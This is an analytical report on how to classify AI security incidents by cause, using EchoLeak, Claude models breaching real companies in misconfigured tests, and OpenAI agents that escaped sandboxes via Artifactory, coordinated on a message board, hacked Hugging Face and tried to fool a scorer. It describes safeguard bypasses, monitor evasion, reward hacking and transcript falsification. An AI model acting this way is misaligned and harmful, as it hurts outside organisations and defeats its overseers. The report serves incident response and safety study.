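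Microsoft had three relevant defences. A classifier checked for prompt injections, a filter removed some external links and certain other content from Copilot's answers, and browser settings restricted which sites could supply content to Copilot's pages. In their demonstration, the researchers bypassed these defences and retrieved data from outside the malicious email.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known exploitation against customers. Nobody in the demonstration intended harm, so the first field should name the researchers and the second should state that they were simulating an adversary. If a criminal had used the same flaw, those two entries would change, but the weakness and the failed safeguards would stay the same. A database with a single field for cause would either count an attack that no customer is known to have suffered or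 leave out a serious flaw.

The leak required the email, Copilot's readiness to follow instructions in retrieved text, its access to internal files while handling an outsider's message, and a route by which data could leave. Each of these passes the but-for test, but so does the employee's question to Copilot, and asking questions is the product's intended use. Because the test alone can't separate a fault from an ordinary condition of use, responders should record the causes that somebody ought to have prevented or could reasonably change.

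Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Anyone reporting an incident should name who assigned its severity score and who assigned its cause.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt also did not limit where the model could search.

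Opus 4.7 could not get the text from its assigned target. It found a real company with almost the same name and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's stolen credentials to enter a live database. In the third case, the test environment shut down the target assigned to an unreleased research model. The model then broke into unrelated systems nearby and stopped once it recognised a real company. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

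Nobody wanted these organisations harmed, though people had told the models to carry out attacks. Anthropic at first attributed the behaviour largely to the models' false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew much of that explanation and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It found biased reasoning, where a model explained away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness, where a model continued the task despite possible harm.

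In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly treated such evidence as real at only about 1% of its steps during the incident. The copies had the advantage of being asked directly, but the gap is too large to be explained by realistic details in the test.

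| Field | EchoLeak demonstration | Mythos 5's package |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what started it | Researchers posing as an outside attacker (high confidence) | The model, during a test that told it to attack a fictional company (high) |
| Whether anyone intended harm | No (high) | No person did (high); how far the model took its targets to be real is unclear (low) |
| Which weakness allowed it | Copilot followed an outsider's text while able to read internal files (high) | Open internet connection (high); biased reasoning and recklessness (medium); origin of these in training (low) |
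| Which safeguard failed | Injection classifier, content filter and browser restrictions (high) | Isolation failed, nobody monitored the logs in real time, and Anthropic had left its cyber safeguards off for the test (high) |
| Whose viewpoint the label takes | The researchers, who saw the whole chain (high) | Anthropic as developer (high); the security company would record an intrusion |

The safeguard field needs separate entries for safeguards that failed, were missing or were turned off by staff, because each calls for a different decision. Anthropic runs these tests without its usual cyber safeguards to measure what a model can do. It later found that the classifiers it uses with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. Its offline monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's package. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions,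 because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

#### Applying the test to the network and the model

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. This is very likely, since the models used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of their test environment. The open connection is therefore a but-for cause of the incidents.

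The models' conduct also passes, at least in part. Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident from a point where the model had found the real company. The model interacted with the company's systems in about 69% of replays, mostly to read pages or data. When Anthropic added a banner to the site saying access was not permitted, the figure fell to about 23%, and a firm prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Adding a record showing the company was real made almost no difference. Opus 4.7 had already described the site as real in its reasoning, but it lacked a reason to doubt that it had permission.

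By contrast, stronger hints that the internet was real did not significantly change what Mythos 5 did, though they made it more likely to mention that possibility. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next step, but in 40% when the model had taken three more turns after the reminder. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Since the effect faded within a few turns and the model took more than 1,800 actions, a clearer prompt at the start might have helped less than these figures suggest.

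Replacing the model is another way to apply the test. In replays of the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the package, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 held back every time. These replays covered a single turn, and Opus 5 was continuing a record that another model had written, so they do not establish how it would have behaved from the beginning. They do make it hard to argue that the open connection was the only cause.

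Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Closing the accidental connection would have prevented the July incidents but not this one.

Anthropic's September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model tried seven more times and also broke into an outside party's system. The lack of a working exit belongs in the record as a further weakness. When Anthropic replayed the research model's incident and gave that model permission to give up and a command for doing so, it abandoned the task in every replay, within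 four turns of finding its target gone.

The Opus 4.7 incident is also a real example of the but-for test's limit. Four separate runs attacked the same company, so cancelling any one of them would not have prevented the breach. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that models from several of its customers were involved. Under a strict but-for test, responders could clear each run, and each developer, by pointing to the others. If they apply the test to all the runs together, they can look for what the runs shared, which was an open connection and a fictional company name that matched a real domain.

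#### Meta, Google and the evaluator

Meta's case looks similar. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator gave the Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness at an undisclosed company. The Information also reported that the model altered the company's internal environment, but Meta had not confirmed this, so that entry should have lower confidence. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) identifies the evaluator as Irregular. Google confirmed an incident in Irregular's tests in September. Irregular had by then traced the disclosures that followed Anthropic's to a single evaluation scenario, but a record for Google should not copy Anthropic's entries just because the two companies shared an evaluator, since the models differed and the prompts and safeguards may have differed too.

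Irregular thinks the incident involving the matching name shows little about any particular model. Its staff had believed the name was fictional, and the real site lacked common security measures, so most leading models could easily break into it. That is a fair point about capability but a weaker one about behaviour, because in Anthropic's replays, models starting from the same position differed widely in how often they chose to proceed.

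### One cause or several?

OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), another machine-written entry in its incident monitor, attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. A manager relying on that description would assign the incident to whoever runs the test network and might never ask anyone to examine the models.

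Assigning each incident a single primary cause is still useful. If the network, model and vendor teams share responsibility equally, each may wait for another to act. Statistics also become harder to compare, because an organisation that counts every cause will appear to have more failures than one that counts each incident once, even if both had the same incidents.

Some writers, including Hoffmann as well as Ezell and colleagues, prefer to list several causes because each may need a different repair. The Anthropic incidents support this view, since different people had to use different methods to fix the open connection and the models' reckless behavior.

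The disagreement over ownership is easier to settle because an organisation can appoint an owner without deciding on a cause. Anthropic did roughly this in July, when it acknowledged that many factors had contributed but approached the fixes as though it alone were responsible. One person can coordinate the response while several teams make repairs.

Statistics can also record more than one cause per incident. Ezell and colleagues point to aviation, where a standard classification system records causes at four levels, from an organisation's processes down to the unsafe act. Analysts can count how many accidents involved each level, though the percentages can total more than 100 because one accident can involve several levels.

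Recording a primary label along with contributing causes could satisfy both sides, but only if everyone chooses the primary label in the same way. Staff can't use the but-for test to choose it, because every cause may have been necessary for the harm. If they pick whichever cause seems most important, the label will change with their opinion, as Anthropic's emphasis did between July and September.

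A more stable rule would make the primary label attack if an adversary compromised the system, misuse if an adversary used it without compromising it, and spontaneous failure if there was no adversary. EchoLeak would then be an attack, marked as a demonstration, and GTG-1002's espionage with Claude Code would be misuse. Anthropic's incidents would be spontaneous failures under both its July and its September accounts, and the difference between the accounts would be recorded under contributing causes, where engineers need it.

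Even with the rule, people could disagree about whether the groups that labelled the oven pictures attacked Google's search or misused it. A victim that knows nothing about the model will also record an attack, so a database needs the viewpoint field to recognise when two reports describe the same event. Even if everyone used the same labels, totals would depend on what counts as one incident. Anthropic counted three incidents in six runs, then four in seven runs, while Irregular does not regard the later disclosures by its customers as materially separate incidents. A shared identifier for linked reports would let analysts count victims, runs or underlying faults, as long as they state which they are counting.

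Recording contributing causes helps with repairs only if someone has to act on them. Each cause should have its own owner, and the record should stay open until every owner has reported back. Irregular had fixed its part of the problem before Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July. If that had been enough to close the record, it would have closed about six weeks before Anthropic published its findings about the models.

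## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, discovered its intrusion itself, unlike the victims that Anthropic had to notify. By the time OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own models, staff at Hugging Face and OpenAI had classified the incident at least four times, each time from different evidence.

### OpenAI's early warnings

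Many of OpenAI's agents trained and took tests in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They could still install software through Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. OpenAI reports that on 8 May 2026, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it could not reach. It tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, but wrote a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database and left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Agents that came across such notes began adding their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the board.

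Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board, along with instances of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI does not report what the team concluded or whom it told. These observations established that a network restriction had failed but were not enough to predict an attack on another company. By then, however, agents had created a repository and a relay on Hugging Face, using login tokens that its users had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence linking that activity to the July intrusion.

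A day after agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory, there was a port-sweep alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents taking a cybersecurity test. The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to find and exploit a flaw in an assigned program. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking, as Anthropic had in its tests. The responders' explanation was correct, and it was plausible because an agent in such a test might well scan a network. They also recognised that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. Neither use was part of the test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

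By 5 July the evidence looked much more like a break-in. Heavy agent traffic had brought Artifactory down. Besides the unauthorised account, responders found unauthorised storage areas and add-on programs that could run commands on the server. They opened a security incident, took the server offline, saved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then rebuilt the service, blocked the routes the agents had used to gain control, and reported the flaw to JFrog. It resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

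This was a sound response to a flaw in a package store, but it did not address the agents' habit of looking for ways out. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board at that time and did not see why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI's responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but this information, which bore directly on whether it was safe to resume testing, had not reached the people who needed it.

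Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the earliest of the new runs they reviewed began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Just after midnight, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they had a new message board. The rebuild had cleared the old messages, but the models retained what they had learned. OpenAI had trained the main model involved while the earlier board existed, and believes this training reinforced improvised communication between agents.

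### Hugging Face's first classification

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Over the following weekend, agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's processing software reveal credentials and then run the agents' commands. By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 production workers (the processes that handle datasets). The agents also gained administrator-level access to one computing cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

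Hugging Face detected the compromise with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. Staff closed the entry route, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and says the company informed law enforcement.

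Hugging Face was right that someone or something had broken in and that AI agents had done the work. Its log contained more than 17,000 events spread across many short-lived sandboxes, which is good evidence of automation. The company also said it did not know which model was involved. It noticed that the software running the agents seemed to be based on a security research tool, which in hindsight suggested a test. At the time this was weak evidence, since criminals can use research tools too, and the GTG-1002 group had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing.

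Hugging Face did not list the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own test. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both suggestions imply that someone had obtained a model for the attack. But Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents to an unreleased OpenAI research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

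Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, so activity on the message board had fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues think an external process ended those runs unexpectedly. Hugging Face could not have told from its own logs whether the runs had ended or an intruder had gone quiet to avoid detection.

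### Hosted models refuse the evidence

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the full log of the intruder's actions. It first tried leading commercial models through their providers' online services. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because, in Hugging Face's words, the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

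The providers also had a triage problem. A request to explain malicious code could equally come from a defender or a criminal, and a provider may have little besides the request to judge by. It can't simply trust a user who says they are investigating an incident, because people who misuse models make the same claim.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers. This kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, on the company's systems. Hugging Face estimates that it finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It advises others to choose and vet such a model before an incident, but adds that it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns security teams not to assume that their response tools will work on real attack material.

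### How the companies joined the cases

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. At the time of contact, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had carried out the attack, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises.

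At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Agents had regained administrator access there, and over the next few hours they took control of other parts of OpenAI's research systems. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. This was the second time they had identified the right source, but OpenAI says that nothing yet connected the alert with Hugging Face.

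The connection came from an account at an outside service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents had used this account as a staging area for stolen credentials and attack files. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files it had preserved from the account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It also reported that it had found the same staging account and the host name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

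The shared credentials are consistent with a single incident, but two attackers could have stolen them independently. The staging account is also ambiguous, because its login details had leaked online and more than one intruder could have used them. The host name is stronger evidence, because an unrelated attacker would have little reason to know the name of a server inside OpenAI's research network. Together, the matches make coincidence very unlikely.

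However, a criminal who had broken into OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face from there could have left exactly the same traces. OpenAI could check this because it had transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues later took 100 random messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the actions that had written them. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They did this to check whether their data was complete, but the result also makes it unlikely that an outsider directed the attack through the board.

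OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the host name, or whether anyone there had recognised it. If Hugging Face had the host name by 17 July, the companies could have linked the cases that day by comparing indicators of compromise. Instead, OpenAI asked about damage to its own data. That was a natural question for a customer, but it could not reveal that OpenAI was the source.

### What the agents were after

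Hugging Face published its revised account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation by stealing the solutions. Hugging Face based the account on about 17,600 actions, which it reconstructed from its own records and from logs on an outside server that the agents had used as a base. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test.

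OpenAI also concluded that the agents had tried to find the solutions online, and it classes this as reward hacking. The two companies' agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because Hugging Face relied on OpenAI's published account of how the agents had escaped. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also notes that an edit to the public account replaced stronger language about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections.

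Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion by studying the agents' written reasoning. An agent passes an ExploitGym task by submitting a secret string, called a flag, which it is supposed to obtain by exploiting a specified flaw. Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how to get the flags without exploiting anything. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

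According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer read transcripts. In fact, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Much of the attack was therefore an attempt to learn about a check that did not exist.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labeled about 60% as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as trying to find solutions or transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they acknowledge that the two motives were often hard to separate.

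Hugging Face could see which files the agents opened but had much less evidence of why. An agent looking for clues about the scorer would have opened the same datasets as one looking for answers, so the company's inference was reasonable. METR and Redwood could read the agents' reasoning, so their account deserves more weight on motive, although the 60% figure is only a rough estimate.

Their evidence has other limits. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, the three investigators spent six days on its premises, and they could not question the main model. They also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). Wijk described the model's analysis as "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.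 Some agents had experimented with falsifying parts of their own transcripts, though the investigators found only small and obvious attempts.

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that impossible tasks contributed. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that could not succeed as intended had more reason to look for another way. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

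### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Experts who broadly agree about these events describe them very differently. The Indian Express wrote that the systems had "gone rogue", Willison calls the incident an "accidental attack", and OpenAI describes "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with incidents six months earlier. The SANS Internet Storm Center considers the attacker's speed and autonomy new but its techniques familiar.

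The evidence supports calling the agents "rogue" if the word means that they knowingly exceeded their instructions. Their task instructions limited them to the specified flaw. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One acknowledged this but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another decided not to take part. A handful considered alerting a person, but none did.

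"Accidental" describes OpenAI's role better than the agents' conduct. Nobody at the company ordered an attack on Hugging Face, but the agents got into its systems deliberately. They planned the work, divided it up and continued after some of them had noted that it was unauthorised.

The evidence is weaker that the agents went "rogue" in the sense of turning against the people in charge. They tried to fool the automated scorer and get past security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about evading humans, though they could not rule out that their scans had missed stronger examples. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Andrew Hall, a researcher at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called this concern for the group one of the most striking findings. It is clearer evidence of loyalty to other agents than of hostility to people,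 but a group of agents that shares stolen passwords can do great harm without hostility.

The word can also draw attention away from what people did. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, turned off safeguards and trained the main model to be highly persistent. It later found that agents had earned rewards in some training tasks by getting round restrictions, and that this behaviour had become more common as training went on. The agents may therefore have been repeating what their training rewarded rather than suddenly disobeying.

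Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988, which he describes as another experiment that escaped the lab. Responders can classify the incident as a spontaneous failure at OpenAI and an intrusion at Hugging Face without answering Schneier's question.

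### What responders could have known

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the agents' activity in May, June and early July but did not connect them. The Indian Express nevertheless reported that the agents had been hacking for two months "without anyone realizing what the agents were doing". Judging the staff's decisions fairly requires separating the evidence available at the time from what investigators learned afterwards.

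| Decision | Evidence available then | Learned later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lets the test continue, 27 June | Agents were scanning the network, exchanging messages and using Artifactory to reach other systems | Agents had gained administrator rights the day before |
| OpenAI resumes evaluations, 7 July | Agents had taken over Artifactory, and some staff knew of the message board | Agents would get out through another unknown flaw |
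| Hugging Face reports an intrusion to law enforcement, by 16 July | Stolen credentials and thousands of automated actions, with no known source | The agents were taking a test at OpenAI |
| OpenAI asks Hugging Face about its own data, 17 July | AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, apparently using a security-research tool | OpenAI's host name and staging account were part of the evidence |

Hugging Face's decision was the best justified, because it had suffered a real intrusion and could not safely wait to learn whether a person was behind it. A more cautious responder might also have listed an escaped test as a possible explanation, but would still have closed the entry route, replaced the credentials and called the police.

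The advice of 27 June is harder to defend. The responders could have seen that the agents had left the bounds of their test without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. They could also have discovered the administrator access, because agents had created two administrator accounts on Artifactory the previous evening. Checking the list of accounts would have been a reasonable step once the responders knew that agents were using the server to reach other systems.

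Before OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July, nobody there could have been expected to know about a flaw that JFrog had not found. But agents had reached the internet in May and taken over Artifactory in June by different methods. A responder who knew both facts could have predicted that the agents would look for another way out, and asked for stronger isolation before the tests resumed. The difficulty was that different people at OpenAI knew each fact.

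On 17 July OpenAI had a similar opportunity. It knew that its agents had recently compromised one of its own servers, and Hugging Face had just described an attack by agents that seemed to be using a security-research tool. These facts justified searching OpenAI's outgoing traffic for connections to Hugging Face, even though they did not make OpenAI the likely culprit, since many organisations run such tools. The effort of a search would have been small compared with the harm of missing a connection.

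OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It estimates that its current monitoring, which includes the half-hour limit on unresolved alerts, would have paged security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after learning what behaviour to look for. A fairer test would run the same monitor on other evaluations from that summer and count how many harmless ones it would have interrupted.

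## What a wrong first classification does to containment and evidence

When OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July 2026, it closed the flaw its agents had used but did not change the agents. Responders choose a response that fits the cause they suspect, and it may do little about any other cause. The table applies this to an AI assistant that can read a company's records and send email.

| First classification | True cause | What the response does | What it misses |
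|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Misuse | Replaces passwords and looks for an intruder | The dishonest employee receives a new password like everyone else |
| Attack | Spontaneous failure | Replaces passwords and blocks outside addresses | A model that misbehaves unprompted will do so again with the new password |
| Misuse | Attack | Bans the account involved | The account's owner may be a victim, and the flaw stays open to the next user |
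| Misuse | Spontaneous failure | Bans a user who happened to trigger a fault | Any other user can trigger it |
| Spontaneous failure | Attack | Rolls back the model or restarts the software | The intruder keeps his access, and planted documents stay where they are |
| Spontaneous failure | Misuse | Retrains the model or changes a setting | The user keeps the account and can try again |
| Any single cause | Mixed cause | Repairs one contribution | The other causes can do harm again |

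A wrong response may still appear to work. Suppose an assistant is leaking data by email, and the team suspects an intruder and replaces its mail password. The assistant cannot send anything until someone gives it the new password, so the leaks stop whatever the cause, and the team may take this as proof of an intruder. Rolling back to an older model can mislead in the same way if that model does not follow a planted instruction that the newer one follows. Before treating the end of the symptoms as evidence, responders should ask whether the same step would have ended them under the other possible causes.

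If responders mistake an attack for a fault, the adversary can use the extra time to prepare something worse, whereas a fault mistaken for an attack will usually continue much as before.

### Triton: an attack treated as a fault

In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which E&E News identifies as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast. These controllers automatically shut down equipment when conditions become dangerous. On a Saturday in June, one of them took part of the plant offline for no apparent reason. Specialists from Schneider Electric, which made the controller, tested it on site and then in a laboratory. They found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

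On 4 August, two emergency systems shut down part of the plant again. This time engineers searched more widely and noticed odd traffic from the office network to workstations that should have been isolated from it. Investigators then found the Triton malware.

Official accounts support the claim that both shutdowns involved an attack. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) confirms that attackers used the malware in June and again in August. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises a still unproven indictment of a Russian government researcher. The indictment alleges that he and others hacked the plant's systems between May and September, and that a fault caused by their malware triggered both shutdowns.

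Neither document covers how the plant explained the June shutdown. The main source for this is Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the August shutdown. According to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), he told a conference that the June inquiry included a mechanical and engineering analysis but no cybersecurity analysis, and attributed the shutdown to a malfunction. The E&E News account is consistent with this, although the two may share sources. Schneider told CyberScoop that its experts handed over the investigation once they had determined that the incident was related to cybersecurity, but did not specify which outage it meant.

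"Malfunction" was partly right, because a fault tripped the controller, but the fault was in software that an intruder had put there. The June tests concentrated on the device that had failed, whereas Gutmanis found the attack tools on an engineering workstation. The FBI notes that Triton changed the controller's firmware in memory. If technicians cut the power to take the controller to the laboratory, they may have erased those changes. This is only a guess, but it would help explain why they found so little.

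The attackers kept working in the meantime. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*, Gutmanis says they ran programs several times in June and July. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports the allegation that they also installed credential-stealing software, then an updated Triton that copied itself to other controllers within hours. Gutmanis says the attack hampered one controller in June and six in August, and that each outage lasted about a week.

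Once the attackers realised that investigators had noticed them, they deleted traces of Triton from the workstations. The plant changed its passwords and added a second login step, but the attackers had altered the phone numbers on some accounts so that the login codes went to them. Later, according to the FBI, they got into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

Engineers could make the June mistake with an AI system by examining only the model that misbehaved and ignoring the mailbox, memory and documents it reads. An intruder in the company's email could also follow their discussion of the supposed bug. However, a safety controller seldom trips without a reason, so one unexplained trip justified a security check. A large AI service produces too much odd output every day for anyone to investigate all of it. A workable rule might require a security inquiry when an unexplained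 failure involves a tool, a credential or data leaving the organisation.

### Illinois: a fault reported as a foreign hack

On 10 November 2011, a state intelligence centre in Illinois reported a cyber intrusion at a public water district. The centre alleged that someone using a Russian internet address had got into the control system and switched it on and off until a water pump burned out.

ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) gives the official correction. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, learned of the reported intrusion on 16 November and obtained a log file, which did not support the claim. It then coordinated with the FBI and sent a team to the site to interview staff, inspect equipment and collect logs. By 23 November, the investigators had found no evidence of an intrusion or stolen credentials and had concluded that there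 was no malicious traffic from Russia or any other foreign source.

The bulletin does not explain the Russian address, but press coverage does, much of it based on a later Senate investigation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012), the supposed hacker was a utility employee who had logged in legitimately during a family holiday. Infowarrior's *DHS Issued False ‘Water Pump Hack’ Report; Called It a ‘Success’*, a repost of a Wired article, calls him a contractor and reports that his name was in the logs. Investigators settled the matter quickly once they spoke to him. According to NBC Bay Area, he later said a phone call would have defused the situation.

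IT World Canada's *No evidence of cyberattack on U.S. water facility* cites a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) source who said the state's reports were initial and inconclusive. Someone leaked their contents, and the public heard about a Russian attack without hearing that the reports were inconclusive. RFE/RL reports that the state centre and DHS's intelligence office kept spreading the claim after the FBI had found it baseless.

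Disproving the hack did not explain why the pump had failed, which ICS-CERT was still analysing thirteen days after the first report. The bulletin does not attribute this to the false report, and a pump failure may take time to diagnose in any case. But the original theory concerned an IP address and stolen passwords, so it would not have helped an engineer find a mechanical or electrical fault.

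An unfamiliar login shortly before an AI system fails could be just as misleading. Responders can call the account's owner, preferably on a number from another source, given what the Triton attackers did to the plant's contact details. If the account belongs to an agent, they can instead check the login against the agent's records, as Alibaba's team did with ROME.

The Illinois case is less informative about containment because the pump had already burned out, the district's customers were unaffected, and the label came from an office away from the site. A misclassified AI fault could do more damage, since the model may keep misbehaving while staff look for a hacker.

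### What each kind of inquiry leaves uncollected

People investigating an attack look for indicators of compromise and may never ask what the model was rewarded for in training, which examples it learned from, or who changed a setting the day before. If a badly designed reward caused the incident, they can collect a lot of well-organised evidence that contains nothing about that reward.

Advice for security teams can reinforce this habit. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI security incident as one in which an AI-specific attack compromises a system or the data and tools it can reach. It recommends keeping at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls, queries to document stores, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. These records are a good minimum for reconstructing an incident with any cause, but investigators of a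 spontaneous failure would also need the model's version, its change history and whatever its developer will disclose about training.

Engineers who mistake an attack for a fault collect failing examples and try to reproduce them. They may neglect the chain of custody, the record of who collected each item, when, and who has handled it since. If they paste logs into a chat, edit a suspicious document to see what happens, or rerun the task in the live mailbox, they may later be unable to show what the intruder left and what they changed themselves. They might also describe the problem in a ticket that the intruder can read.

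Both groups can ask what the affected session could reach, a question Meghnagi and colleagues recommend for judging the possible damage. The answer covers the documents the session could retrieve, the tools it could use and the other systems that trusted its output. It depends on permissions, so responders can work it out before they know anyone's motives.

### The order in which evidence disappears

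Evidence about an AI incident usually disappears in the order below, although a repair can destroy any of it early.

| Evidence | When it usually disappears | What can destroy it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| The model's context | When the request or session ends, unless a log keeps it | Restarting the assistant |
| Retrieved documents, as the model read them | When someone edits a document or software refreshes the index | Deleting a suspect document or rebuilding the index |
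| Agent memory | As the agent adds and overwrites entries | Resetting the agent |
| Short-retention logs | After hours, days or weeks, depending on the settings | Restarting or reinstalling the software |
| A hosted model version | When the provider updates or retires it | Changing versions without asking the provider to keep the old one |

The exact order depends on how each system works. An agent's memory might last for months if left alone, but a reset can erase it in a second. The first classification therefore affects which evidence survives. A team that suspects a bug may restart the assistant and lose the context. If it suspects poisoning, it may purge the memory and lose the only copy of the suspect text.

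Files in a document store can change while keeping the same name, which can mislead investigators. If the log records only that the assistant read "supplier-terms", and someone has since edited that file, nobody can tell whether it contained an instruction when the assistant read it. Responders need the text that the model received, or a dated copy of the file.

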